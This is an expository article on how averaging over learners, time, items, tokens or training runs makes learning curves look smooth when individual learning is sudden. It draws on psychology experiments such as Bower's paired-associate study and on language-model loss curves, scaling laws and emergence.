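# What smooth average loss curves hide about sudden gains in capability

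## What a learning curve averages over

A learning curve plots performance or error against the amount of practice or training. Psychologists draw these curves for people and laboratory animals, and AI researchers draw them for neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers called weights. In both fields the published curve is usually an average, and an average can have a shape that none of the individual curves has.

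Suppose ten people practise a task for ten days and take a test each evening, scoring 0 if they fail and 1 if they pass. One person first passes on day 1, another on day 2, and so on, and nobody who has passed ever fails again. The group's average rises in a straight line from 0.1 on day 1 to 1.0 on day 10. On day 4 the average is 0.4, but four people score 1 and six score 0. The steady rise is an averaging artefact, a feature of the average curve that no individual curve shares. The average curve would look exactly the same if the test gave partial credit and everyone's score rose by 0.1 each day.

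In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated a noisier version, with 50 learners sorting items into categories over 100 blocks of six trials. Each learner's underlying accuracy stayed near chance (50%), then jumped to nearly 100% from one block to the next. The timing of the jump varied widely across learners, with a mean at block 50 and a standard deviation of 32 blocks. When Smith and Ell averaged the learners' accuracy at each block, the group appeared to learn gradually, which was, in their words, "what no participant was doing". Because they built the jumps into the simulation, it isn't evidence of how real people learn, but it does show that a group curve can look gradual when every learner improves suddenly.

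### Loss, checkpoints and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that treats text as a string of tokens, which may be words, parts of words, single characters or numbers. In pre-training, the first stage of its training, the network processes a very large body of text. At each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The model always predicts from the true text up to that point, even where the token it rated most probable was wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this practice under its usual name, teacher forcing.

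The standard measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the text reads "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token. The loss is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 4.61 at 0.01, and zero at 1.

Per-example loss is the loss on one text or token, and aggregate loss is the mean of these values over all the text used to score the model. Even with two tokens, the mean can't distinguish a model that predicts one well and the other very poorly from a model that gives both a low probability. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to one correct token and 0.01 to the other has an average loss of 2.36, as does a model that assigns about 0.095 to both.

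Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Scoring a series of checkpoints on the same text gives a learning curve. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) did this for Pythia 160M, a small open model with 160 million weights. On a fixed sample of text, the loss fell from 3.734 at step 1,000 (a step is one update of the weights) to 3.140 at step 2,000, 2.964 at 3,000, 2.801 at 5,000 and 2.677 at 10,000. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens therefore rose from about 2.4% to 6.9%. Over the same steps, the model's accuracy on one two-way choice between names fell below 50% and then recovered, but the average loss improved steadily and showed neither change.

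Loss falls so regularly that researchers fit it with scaling laws, which are smooth formulas, usually power laws, that link loss to model size, data or computation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, write the common form as L(a) = k·a^(−α) + E. Here a is the quantity that grows, E is the loss that remains however large a becomes, and k and α are fitted constants. If α is 0.1, for example, every tenfold increase in a removes about a fifth of the loss above E. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) cautions that these laws summarise observations and do not follow from any inviolable principle. Developers have still found them dependable enough to use when dividing a computing budget between bigger models and more data.

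### Benchmarks and emergence

Most people care less about next-token loss itself than about a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do on a defined kind of task when prompted properly or set up well. They usually measure capabilities with a benchmark, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. The score is often the share of items the model gets right, so it is also an average.

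*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper, accepted that scaling laws predict a model's loss reliably, but called loss an unreliable predictor of performance on individual tasks. Discussions of emergence start from this gap, but the word has several meanings. The *International AI Safety Report* applies "emergent behaviour" to anything an AI system does that its developers or users did not explicitly program or intend, without mentioning size or speed. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* notes that other definitions require an ability to appear suddenly at a certain scale. For learning curves, the useful definition lies between these two. A capability is emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and its appearance was not predictable from the smaller models' scores.

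Zhao (2026) argues in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that a claim of emergence must specify the quantity that is growing, the distribution of questions and the scoring rule. A sudden jump may disappear under a different scoring rule, which is why there has been a long dispute over whether many reported cases of emergence were real.

### Five things that disappear into one line

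A learning curve may average over learners, stretches of time, test items, tokens or training runs, and many average over more than one of these.

The ten people above are the simplest case of averaging over learners. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022), a review of how animals learn from rewards, partly blames such averaging for the belief that this learning is always slow. Researchers align all their animals' records by the first day of training and average them. Because individuals improve at different moments, the average rises gradually.

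The same review objects to averaging over time. Laboratories commonly record one score per animal per session. If a mouse is right 50% of the time in the first half of a session and 90% of the time in the second, its recorded score is 70%, a level at which it never performed. Sliding windows cause a similar problem. In *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, the conventional analysis of 20 subjects used a window that spanned the breaks between sessions and produced a smooth S-shaped curve that completely hid the effects of those breaks.

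Averaging over items poses a different problem, because gains on some items can cancel out losses on others. Zhao splits a benchmark into easy and hard questions. Suppose accuracy on the easy half falls from 80% to 60% while accuracy on the hard half rises from 10% to 30%, so that the overall score stays at 45% throughout. If the easy half then stops falling while the hard half keeps improving, the overall score starts to climb, and someone who saw only that score would date the improvement on hard questions far too late.

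Aggregate loss averages over tokens, often millions of them. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that sharp gains occur throughout training and that the single loss curve hides most of them. They also point out that even one token's loss curve can combine the effects of several skills, which the network acquires at different times. They therefore split the loss further, along separate directions in weight space.

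Finally, a learning curve can average over training runs. Two runs of the same recipe can start from different random weights, set by the seed. Runs that differ only in their seed are like different learners given the same lessons, so averaging over seeds brings back the ten-person problem. Scaling curves also combine many runs, but usually not by averaging. To study the effect of data, Wang and colleagues trained one type of model 50 times on between 1 and 35 billion tokens, tuned the settings for each budget, and traced the lower edge of the results. This edge is an envelope rather than a mean, but its points still come from different networks, and no single network had losses that followed it.

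### Steps, sizes and release dates

The horizontal axis causes as much confusion as the vertical one, because "the model suddenly learned to do it" can mean a sudden gain over training steps within one run, over model size across runs, or over release date across products.

Wang and colleagues study training steps and model size separately. For training steps, they followed one model with 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights) through 300 billion tokens. For size, they trained 60 models from scratch, ranging from roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens each, and arranged them in order of size. Only the first experiment follows a network through time, because the second compares separate networks of different sizes.

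Claims of emergence mostly concern model size. A capability that is missing at one billion parameters and present at ten billion could have developed slowly throughout the larger model's training or in a short burst halfway through. Comparing finished models can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the width of the apparent jump depends partly on which sizes researchers chose to train.

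Release dates are an even messier axis. Successive products from one company differ in size, data, later rounds of training, the software tools attached to the model and the computation spent on each answer, and the company chooses when to release them. A leap between two releases may reflect any of these, and the public doesn't see the versions in between. When people say that AI has suddenly become able to do something, most probably have this axis in mind, but the most detailed evidence on abrupt learning comes from within single training runs.

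### Measuring abruptness

The suddenness of a gain can be measured from two points in training: t10, when performance has covered 10% of the distance from its starting level to its final level, and t90, when it has covered 90%. The measure is (t90 − t10) / t90, the share of training up to t90 that the rise occupied. A share near zero means that the learner improved little for a long time and then improved almost at once, while a share near one means that the rise began near the start of training.

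Researchers on animal learning already use landmarks of this kind. *Information, certainty, and learning*, a study of conditioning in rats, finds the trial on which responding reaches each tenth of its peak rate, from 10% to 90%. Because a rat's responding varies a lot from trial to trial, the study takes these points from the slope of the cumulative response count. Dividing each point by t90, the 90% point, also puts a rat trained for a few hundred trials and a network trained for a hundred thousand steps on the same scale.

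For the ten people, the group average reaches 10% on day 1 and 90% on day 9, which gives a share of eight ninths, or 89%. The person who succeeds on day 10 makes the whole rise between two evening tests, so that person's share is at most 10%. The share for the person who succeeds on day 1 can't be determined, because there is no earlier test. Checkpoints have the same limit, since a rise that falls entirely between two of them can only be known to be narrower than the gap.

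A fixed definition also helps prevent the choice of axis from misleading readers. Researchers often plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up equal space. For example, two rises in a run of 100,000 steps could be plotted on either a linear axis from 0 to 100,000 or a logarithmic axis from 100 to 100,000.

| The rise runs from | Share of prior training | Width on the linear axis | Width on the logarithmic axis |
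| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| step 1,000 to step 10,000 | 90% | 9% | 33% |
| step 80,000 to step 100,000 | 20% | 20% | 3% |

The early rise looks abrupt and the late one gradual on the linear plot, but the reverse is true on the logarithmic plot. The share depends only on the ratio of t90 to t10, so it always ranks rises by abruptness in the same order as the logarithmic plot.

That choice lets late rises qualify as abrupt rather easily. A rise lasting 2,000 steps takes up 50% of the training so far if it ends at step 4,000, but only 2% if it ends at step 100,000. If someone tests a model every 5,000 steps, either rise could start and finish between two tests, so the number of steps is more useful to them than the share.

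The problem divides into three questions. What can an average hide, and under what conditions? When researchers break the average into its parts, do they find real steps, or only slopes somewhat steeper than the average's? Could a model acquire a harmful capability between one safety test and the next while its loss and benchmark scores kept changing as smoothly as before?

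## How averaging turns steps into a smooth curve

Suppose each learner in a group scores 0 until some moment T, the learner's onset, and 1 from then on, and that T varies from one learner to the next. The group's average score at time t is then the share of learners whose onset is at or before t. The curve climbs steeply where many onsets fall close together and flattens where there are few. Its slope therefore measures how many learners are stepping at that moment, not how fast any of them improves.

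In Smith and Ell's simulation, each learner jumped from one block to the next, but the timing of the jumps varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 blocks. The middle 80% of jumps should fall between about block 9 and block 91, so the group average appears to rise gradually over some 80 blocks. If the standard deviation were 3 blocks, the average would rise between about block 46 and block 54.

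Averaging can also create a false plateau when onsets come in clusters. If half a class steps from 0 to 1 around day 10 and the other half around day 50, the average rises to 0.5, stays there for weeks and then rises again, although no student was ever half-way. Novikov (2026) warns in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* that averaging over learners or skills can produce such plateaus. In 1899, Bryan and Harter reported plateaus in people learning telegraph code and explained them as a hidden reorganisation of the skill. A plateau in a group curve can't support that explanation without the individual records.

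### Why the curve can't be read backwards

The average of many sudden jumps from 0 to 1 can closely match any curve that rises from 0 to 1 without falling. If one of 100 learners jumps when the curve reaches 0.01, another when it reaches 0.02, and so on up to 1, their average stays within 0.01 of the curve. But 100 learners who each follow the curve have nearly the same average. So do many groups in between, with short rises that start at widely spread times or longer rises that start closer together.

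When all the learners have the same shape of curve and differ only in onset, the squared width of the group's rise equals the squared spread of the onsets plus the squared width of the individual rise. Width here is the standard deviation of the times at which the gains occur, and spread is the standard deviation of the onsets. A group rise 50 blocks wide could therefore come from instant learning with an onset spread of 50 blocks, from individual rises 30 blocks wide with an onset spread of 40, or from individual rises 50 blocks wide with identical onsets.

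An average can thus be far more gradual than the curves that make it up, but not far more abrupt. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the group average rises from 0.1 to 0.9 within ten trials. The mean gain is 0.8, and since nobody can gain more than 1, at least 60% of the learners must have gained half a point or more. An abrupt group curve is therefore good evidence that individuals changed abruptly, while a smooth one is compatible with either gradual or abrupt individual change.

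The direction of averaging also affects the curve's shape. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent*, a post on methods, pictures five people whose error rates climb equally steeply as problems get harder, but from different starting points. The usual vertical average, which takes the mean error rate at each difficulty, is shallower than all five curves. A horizontal average, which takes the mean difficulty at which people reach each error rate, reproduces the middle person's curve exactly. For the ten people who first pass a test on days 1 to 10, the horizontal average is a single step at day 5.5. Readers can't calculate it from the published group curve, because it requires the ten separate records.

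### How steps produce exponentials and power laws

Two shapes dominate a century of learning curves, the exponential and the power law, and simple populations of steps produce both.

If a learner who hasn't yet stepped has the same chance c of stepping on every trial, the probability that they still haven't stepped after n trials is (1 − c)^n, which is close to e^(−cn) for small c. Averaged over many learners, the remaining error therefore falls exponentially. Radioactive decay works the same way. Each atom decays suddenly, at an unpredictable moment, but the number of undecayed atoms in a sample falls along a smooth curve.

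A single learner can produce this curve if the average is taken over situations. In a model Novikov describes, a learner encounters K equally common situations at random and masters each one the first time. The share still unmastered after t encounters is (1 − 1/K)^t. With 100 situations, 37% are still unmastered after 100 encounters. The share declines smoothly even though the learner masters each situation in one step.

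Power laws appear when the chance of stepping varies. Write λ for one learner's rate, so that the probability of still waiting at time t is e^(−λt). Let λ follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, with shape a and a second parameter b that make the mean rate a/b. The group's average is the integral of e^(−λt) against the gamma density:

∫ e^(−λt) · b^a λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a) dλ = (b / (b + t))^a

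The two exponentials combine into e^(−(b+t)λ). The remaining standard integral equals Γ(a)/(b + t)^a, and the factor Γ(a) cancels. For t much larger than b, the result falls as t^(−a), which is a power law.

With a = 1 and b = 10, the mean rate is 0.1. Here is how that mixed group compares with a group in which everyone has a rate of exactly 0.1:

| Time | Still waiting, everyone at 0.1 | Still waiting, mixed rates | Mean rate of those still waiting, mixed rates |
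| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.100 |
| 10 | 37% | 50% | 0.050 |
| 30 | 5% | 25% | 0.025 |
| 90 | 0.01% | 10% | 0.010 |

The last column shows why the curve has a long tail. Fast learners step early, so the learners who have yet to step are increasingly the slow ones, and the mixed group's progress slows to a tenth of its initial pace by time 90. Each learner's chance of stepping stays constant throughout, but the average alone could suggest that practice brings diminishing returns.

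The algebra is the same if e^(−λt) represents, rather than a probability, the remaining error of a learner who improves gradually. We therefore can't infer from a power law in the average that individuals follow power laws, or that they improve in steps. Distributions of rates other than the gamma can also produce a power law. For example, if rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum m, the average approaches 1/(mt). The power-law tail does require some very slow learners, because if no rate is below a fixed minimum, the average eventually drops at least as fast as an exponential with that minimum rate.

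Psychologists have debated this at length. Some argue that individuals improve exponentially and only the averages follow power laws. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of such curves in machine learning, raises this debate because some machine-learning studies average hundreds or thousands of curves to approximate the "true" curve. The review says individual curves need to be fitted too, since people who apply these methods often have only one training set.

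Novikov adds that a power law can come not only from differences between learners but also from differences in how often situations occur or, in neural network training, in how fast separate components of the error shrink. Exponentials and power laws can be told apart clearly only over a long range of practice, and Novikov considers it practically impossible to identify the mechanism from the curve. That is right about the curve, but the order of successes and failures in individual records contains more information, which a psychologist at Stanford used in 1961.

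### Bower's model of learning in one step

In *Application of a Model to Paired-Associate Learning*, Bower (1961) had 29 people learn ten pairs each. Each prompt was two consonants, and the answer was either 1 or 2, with each number correct for five prompts. On every trial, the person went through the ten cards in shuffled order, answered each one, guessing if necessary, and was then given the correct answer. The session ended after two perfect runs through the deck.

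In Bower's model, an item is either unlearned or learned. On each trial, an unlearned item has the same probability c of becoming learned, whatever happened before, and a learned item stays learned. People always answer a learned item correctly. On an unlearned item, they guess among the N possible answers and are right with probability 1/N. Psychologists call this step-like process all-or-none learning.

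An error on trial n requires two things. The item must have stayed unlearned through the n − 1 trials before, which has probability (1 − c)^(n−1), and the guess must be wrong, which has probability 1 − 1/N. The error rate on trial n is therefore:

q(n) = (1 − 1/N)(1 − c)^(n−1)

The model's error rates over all trials sum to (1 − 1/N)/c errors per item. Bower's participants averaged 1.45 errors per item with N = 2, so he estimated c at 0.344. With no other parameter to adjust, the model predicts error rates of 0.50, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.14 on the first four trials, and 0.04 on the seventh. Participants were right 96% of the time on trial 7, matching the prediction.

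The linear model, the main rival to the all-or-none model, treats learning as gradual but predicts exactly the same average curve. In the linear model, every trial strengthens the association a little and cuts the item's probability of error by the fraction c, so an item that starts at 0.50 goes to 0.33, then 0.22, then 0.14. In the all-or-none model, each item's error probability is either 0.50 or zero, and 0.22 is an average over all the items, which falls as more of them are learned. Testing more participants would measure this curve more precisely, but the curve still couldn't show which model is right.

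The models make different predictions about what happens after an error. In the all-or-none model, an error means that the item was still unlearned, no matter how late the error comes. The item then has a 0.344 chance of being learned on that trial. If it isn't learned, the next response is another guess, with a 0.5 chance of being wrong, so the probability of a second error is 0.656 × 0.5, or 0.33. In the linear model, all items have reached the same strength, so an error gives no information about the item, and the probability of another error is the general error rate on the next trial.

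| An error on trial | Chance of an error on the next trial, all-or-none | Chance of an error on the next trial, linear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Bower counted how often errors fell on two consecutive trials. The average per item was 0.486, against a prediction of 0.479 from the all-or-none model and 0.288 from the linear one. Divided by 1.45 errors per item, these figures put the chance of an error straight after an error at about a third in the data and in the all-or-none model, and at 0.20 in the linear model. (Bower's table lists 0.730 for the linear model's chance of a success after an error, which would make this last figure 0.27. That doesn't agree with the count of consecutive errors in the same table, and the discrepancy flatters the linear model.)

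To test whether the risk of error falls with practice, Bower added data from 47 people in similar experiments, bringing the total to 760 item records. For each trial from 1 to 6, Bower took the items missed on that trial and counted the later errors on them. Items missed on trial 1 averaged 2.05 later errors. By Bower's rough calculation, the linear model implied that this average would fall by 25% per trial, to 1.54 after an error on trial 2 and about 0.5 after an error on trial 6, but the observed average stayed nearly level.

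The all-or-none model came closer to the data than the linear model on 17 of the 19 statistics that both predicted. Bower also tested how well each model predicted the next response from the three before it, using a chi-square statistic that should be about 7 for a correct model. The statistic was 9.40 for the all-or-none model and 98.36 for the linear model.

That result rules out the linear model Bower fitted, which gave every person and every item the same c. Gradual learning at different rates is harder to exclude. If some items are harder than others, late errors come mostly from the hard ones, and the chance of another error won't fall as quickly as in the table. I doubt such differences explain Bower's level line, because they would have had to cancel the decline almost exactly, but the mean curve is compatible with that explanation. Bower had also made the task as simple as possible.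 People knew the answers in advance and only had to match them to prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone learns a complicated skill in one step.

### What a group curve can still test

Krechevsky had already insisted in the 1930s that only the study of actual individuals gives valid information about behaviour, as Moore and Kuchibhotla recount. William Estes made the objection to averaging precise in a 1956 paper on inference from group curves. According to Smith and Ell, he warned that infinitely many different sets of individual curves could produce the same mean curve, and that averaged data generally can't show what form the individual curves take.

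Estes thought psychologists could still use averaged curves to test ideas about individual learning. They could propose a form for the individual curve, work out what average it would produce, and compare that with the group's curve. A mismatch counts against the proposal, but a match is weaker evidence because other proposals may predict the same average, as the linear and all-or-none models did in Bower's study.

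How strictly a group average tests a proposed learning curve depends on the curve's mathematical form. If every learner improves along a straight line, the average is also a straight line, with the mean slope and mean starting point, so a clearly curved average shows that not every learner does. Exponentials with the same rate average to an exponential with that rate, even if learners start and finish at different levels. But exponentials with different rates don't average to an exponential, so the parameters fitted to a group curve may not describe any individual learner. Group means are still the right tool for questions about means, such as whether a new way of teaching reduces the total number of errors.

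### Recovering the individual curves

Once researchers have the separate records, they can try to undo the averaging, but every method for doing this can also create the pattern it is meant to detect.

The backward learning curve, which Hayes introduced in 1953, lines learners up by when they reach a chosen criterion instead of when they start. The researcher labels the block in which each learner meets the criterion as block 0, then averages across learners at each block before and after it. Smith and Ell placed block 0 at the start of a long run at 83% correct, or five trials out of six. When they realigned their 50 simulated learners, the smooth group curve turned back into a sudden jump.

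Alignment also biases the scores around block 0. The block just before it can't contain a score that meets the criterion, or the run would have started earlier, and the blocks just after it can't contain a score that misses. Chance therefore lowers the scores before block 0 and raises them after it. To measure this distortion, Smith and Ell simulated 676 combinations of accuracy before and after the change, 10,000 times each. For learners who go from about 55% to about 96%, there was almost no distortion once they averaged over many blocks. But all these simulated learners changed in a single step or not at all, so the simulations estimate only how much alignment exaggerates a real jump. To test whether gradual learning could look sudden, Smith and Ell ran models that learn gradually through a similar analysis.

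A looser criterion can produce a jump even when no learner has improved. Suppose learners are right 75% of the time throughout, and their records are scored in blocks of six trials and aligned on the first block with at least five right. All earlier blocks have four right or fewer and average 59%. Block 0, where the records are aligned, averages 89%, and later blocks average 75%. The aligned curve therefore shows a jump of 30 points and a lasting gain of 16. Aligning each record on its highest score or its largest single increase has the same effect, because it also selects the luckiest moments. One remedy is to choose the alignment point from half the trials, such as the odd-numbered ones, and plot only the other half. In this example the plotted half would stay at 75% throughout, but a real jump would still appear.

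Suppes and Ginsberg (1963), in *A Fundamental Property of All-or-None Models*, proposed a different test, which doesn't require every learner to have the same c, as Bower's comparison does. If learning is all-or-none, every response before a learner's last error is a guess, so accuracy over those responses should stay flat however long the learner takes. The test has to leave out the last error itself, because including it would add a guaranteed failure to every record. When Suppes and Ginsberg applied the test to Bower's data, accuracy before the last error stayed near 50% over the first seven trials, while overall accuracy climbed to 96%. Their chi-square for any change in accuracy before the last error was 0.97, and chance alone would give about 6.

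They ran 16 such tests on seven experiments with children, adults and rats, and none showed a significant change. They then found that their method was flawed. Pooling by trial number mixes learners who are about to finish with learners who have barely begun, so pooled accuracy can stay flat even when each learner's accuracy changes. For example, if each learner is right 50% of the time until the final block before the last error and 80% of the time in that block, and a quarter of the remaining learners are in their final block at any given point, pooled accuracy is 57.5% in every block, even though every learner improves before the last error.

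To remove this bias, Suppes and Ginsberg divided each learner's responses before the last error into quarters and averaged each quarter across learners, producing what are called Vincent curves. Bower's raw data weren't available for this check, but six of the ten curves from the other experiments departed significantly from flat. In one experiment, students chose between two keys, only one of which was ever rewarded. Their accuracy over the four quarters was 45%, 45%, 54% and 79%, although the pooled test had found no significant change. Suppes and Ginsberg judged that the all-or-none model accounted for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the data.

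Those rising curves don't prove gradual learning. A person who jumps from 50% to 95% will still slip occasionally, so the last error may come well after the jump, and the final quarter will then include responses from before and after the jump. Suppes and Ginsberg tried to limit this by ignoring errors after a long run of correct answers, 16 in a row in one experiment with children. But at 95% accuracy, the chance of getting 16 in a row right is only 44%. They suggested another explanation, a model in which the learner acquires two elements separately, each in one step. Performance then passes through an intermediate level, and averaging over learners who reach that level at different times turns the two steps into a slope.

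The horizontal axis of a Vincent curve no longer measures practice, because a quarter of one learner's record may be three trials and a quarter of another's thirty. The Psychonomic Society post discusses the same technique for response times, says its apparent advantage may be "largely illusory", and favors hierarchical Bayesian models. These models assume a form for the individual curve, let its parameters differ from person to person, and fit everyone's data together. They handle differences between people well, but the researcher still chooses the form, and a model that allows only steps will fit steps to every learner's data.

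Change-point detection avoids alignment but has the same weakness. Gallistel and colleagues developed a version that many animal researchers use. It works on each animal's cumulative record, a running total of responses plotted against trials. Steady responding gives a straight line, and a change in the rate bends it. *NMDA receptor-dependent plasticity in the nucleus accumbens*, a study of how animals learn cues for reward, explains that plotting a total plays down random variation between trials and makes lasting changes stand out. At each trial, the algorithm draws a straight line from the start of the record to the current trial and finds the point where the record strays furthest from it. If the response rates before and after that point differ by more than a preset statistical threshold, the algorithm marks a change point and starts again from there.

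A low threshold produces false change points from runs of luck, while a high one causes the method to miss small changes or date them late. A more serious problem is that the method describes every record as a series of constant rates, so it divides even a slow, steady improvement into steps. A change point shows that the animal's behaviour changed, but to tell whether the change was abrupt, the researcher must also fit a gradual curve to the same record and compare the two fits, with a penalty for extra parameters. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, made a similar comparison on 25,280 individual records of 500 measurements each and found that several power laws joined end to end fitted better than a single smooth one.

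## Evidence from people that individual learning can be sudden

In 1957 Irvin Rock concluded that people form an association in a single trial, rather than strengthening it gradually through repetition as psychologists had long assumed. He had adults learn a list of letter-number pairs. One group studied the same pairs on every trial. In the other group, Rock replaced each pair a person missed with a new one, so their final list contained only pairs they had got right after a single showing. The two groups needed about the same number of trials. If a missed pair had been partly learned, replacing it should have slowed the second group down.

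Benton Underwood and Geoffrey Keppel objected that people tend to miss the hard pairs, so replacing missed pairs leaves a list of easy ones. If learning is all-or-none, the group with replacements should then have learned faster than the other group, not at the same rate. Suppose a large stock of pairs contains equal numbers of easy ones, which a person has a 60% chance of learning on each showing, and hard ones, with a 20% chance. From a list of six easy and six hard pairs, the person misses about seven after the first showing, and two-thirds of those are hard. If they study the same seven again, they will learn 33% of them. If they study seven new pairs from the stock, they will learn 40%. A tie could therefore mean that the easier pairs made up for partial learning that was lost when Rock replaced the missed ones. In 1962 Underwood, Keppel and a colleague, Rehula, took the lists that learners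 with replacements had ended up with and gave them to new people, who found them easier than ordinary lists.

In 1960 William Estes ran an experiment that didn't depend on replacing anything. He showed people each pair once, then tested them twice without giving the answers in between. They got about half the pairs right on the first test. On the second, they got about 70% of those right again, but only about 10% of the pairs they had missed. If one showing had strengthened every pair equally, people should have done about as well on the missed pairs as on the others. But pairs differ in difficulty here too, and a pair might gain strength without reaching the level at which a person can produce the answer. In 1964 Estes reviewed the evidence from several kinds of experiment. Suppes referred readers to that review in *Mathematical Concept Formation in Children* and described the question as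 one of the most discussed in psychological theory.

### Problems with one thing to discover

Gordon Bower and Tom Trabasso addressed the dispute with a task in which people have only one thing to learn, which is the feature that determines a figure's category. A person sees a series of figures that vary in colour, size, shape and other features, sorts each one into one of two categories, and is then told the correct answer. *Component Learning in the Four-Category Concept Problem* (Trabasso and Bower, 1964) recounts that accuracy stayed flat at 50% before people solved the problem in several of these experiments. It stayed flat both in backward learning curves and in Vincent curves, which compare fractions of each person's record.

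In a 1964 experiment, Trabasso and Bower gave 120 junior-college students a harder problem, with four categories that depended on both colour and shape. Orange circles belonged in category 1, orange triangles in 2, blue circles in 3 and blue triangles in 4. Size and two other features were irrelevant. Two groups of 40 received half the rule on a card, so they only had to discover the other half. Before their last error, these students were right about 55% of the time, slightly above the expected 50% for reasons Trabasso and Bower couldn't explain. But the students showed no sign of improving. They averaged 4.31 errors in the first half of that period and 4.23 in the second, and were about as likely to be right after an error (54%) as after a success (55%).

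The third group had to find the whole rule, and its average curve looked gradual. Accuracy rose from 30% in the first five trials to 67% in trials 21 to 25 and 95% in trials 46 to 50. Even before people made their last error, accuracy rose from about a quarter to about a half, which seems to rule out all-or-none learning. Trabasso and Bower proposed that each person made two separate jumps. Someone who knew neither half of the rule would be right 25% of the time, someone who knew one half 50%, and someone who knew both 100%. Averaging over people who jumped at different times would produce the gradual curve.

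Trabasso and Bower could test this explanation because the other two groups had each learned half the rule. Those groups' errors implied a 4.7% chance of discovering a half on any trial. From that number alone, they predicted that people would average 18.56 errors on the whole problem, and the third group averaged 18.65. A rival model, in which people memorise the four combinations of colour and shape separately, each in one step, predicted 15.90. The two-jump model predicted the spread of finishing times less well. The trial of the last error had a standard deviation of 17.8, against a predicted 23.3, so people finished closer together than they would if their chance of discovery were the same on every trial. This is stronger evidence against a constant chance than against sudden learning, because people could still learn each half suddenly if their chance of discovering it increased with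 practice. When Trabasso and Bower rescored each answer separately for colour and for shape, they found further discrepancies with the simple model, which assumes that work on one half of the rule never interferes with the other.

### Where the flat line bends

Suppes and Ginsberg's seven experiments show how much the suddenness of learning depends on the material. They checked ten curves by quarters. Eight of the curves came from people, and four of those eight were not flat.

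In an experiment by Stoll, children's accuracy before their last error stayed nearly flat for some concepts and rose for others. Sixteen kindergarten children learned to tell triangles, quadrilaterals and pentagons apart, and sixteen others learned acute, right and obtuse angles. Between the first and last quarters of the record before the last error, accuracy went from 66% to 63% for quadrilaterals and from 51% to 53% for right angles, but from 59% to 84% for acute angles. Obtuse angles also failed the test for flatness, though their accuracy was erratic, at 71%, 54%, 76% and 81% in successive quarters. In another experiment, on binary numbers, the accuracy of children who mastered the concepts rose from 62% to 82% before their last error.

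People can also know much of a task while their accuracy is flat. In an experiment with 48 first-grade children, each child decided whether two small sets of objects were the same. Pooled accuracy before the last error was flat at about 80%, and guessing would have given 50%, so the children evidently knew a good deal before the final step. Perhaps they could already reject sets of different sizes and only had to work out what else counted as "the same". In such a case, the last jump completes a skill the child had mostly learned, and someone who looked only at the jump would overestimate how much the child learned in it.

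Later work found a similar pattern. *Concept Formation by Kindergarten Children in a Card Sorting Task* reports that an all-or-none model fitted most of the data from Suppes and his collaborators, but that performance usually improved somewhat just before children reached the criterion. That improvement could be gradual learning or the kind of intermediate step that Trabasso and Bower found. More narrowly, the concept experiments do show that some people learning some concepts make no measurable improvement until they have almost finished.

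### Discovering a rule

More recent experiments on category learning show the clearest jumps. In one that Smith and Ell analysed, people sorted striped patches whose stripes varied in width and angle, with a simple rule separating the categories. In another, people sorted rectangles that varied in size and in the density of lit pixels, and got feedback only at the end of each block of trials. Smith and Ell aligned people's records on the same criterion as in their simulation. Average accuracy rose from 56% before the criterion block to 97% from then on in the first experiment, and from 55% to 96% in the second. In both, nearly all of the gain came between one block of six trials and the next.

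Alignment alone can create an apparent jump, so Smith and Ell put two standard models of category learning through the same analysis. ALCOVE classifies a new item by its similarity to remembered ones, and COVIS tests explicit rules. Both adjust their internal numbers slightly after each trial. Both appeared to jump at the criterion, but the jump was almost entirely an artefact. When Smith and Ell fitted ALCOVE to the human data, stopped its learning just before the criterion and tested it for another 100 blocks, it was already right more than 90% of the time. The true change at the criterion was small in all 8,960 settings of ALCOVE and 23,040 settings of COVIS that they tried. People, by contrast, had stayed close to chance for many blocks before the criterion.

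These results are hard to explain without a rapid change in most individuals. The timing of the change is known only to within a block of six trials, so a person might have taken several trials to settle on the rule. The analysis also covers only people who reached the criterion. Small changes in a neural network's weights can sometimes change its behaviour sharply, so Smith and Ell go too far when they conclude that models that learn in small increments will inevitably predict gradual change. The two models they tested also don't represent every system that learns incrementally.

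### Noticing that a list has come before

Rule tasks encourage people to look for an answer. Simple repetition is a harder test of whether learning can be sudden, because it is where psychologists had most reason to expect gradual learning. In a task that Donald Hebb introduced in 1961, people see a series of lists and recall each one immediately. One list recurs among others that appear only once, but participants aren't told this. On average, recall of the repeated list improves steadily, by only a few percentage points per repetition. Musfeld, Souza and Oberauer (2023), in *Repetition learning is neither a continuous nor an implicit process*, found that the average rises slowly because people begin learning at different times.

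Musfeld and Oberauer (2026), in *Revisiting Hebb*, examined two data sets of about 300 people each. An arrangement of six coloured squares appeared 30 times in one, and a sequence of nine consonants appeared 20 times in the other. The group curves rose gradually in both.

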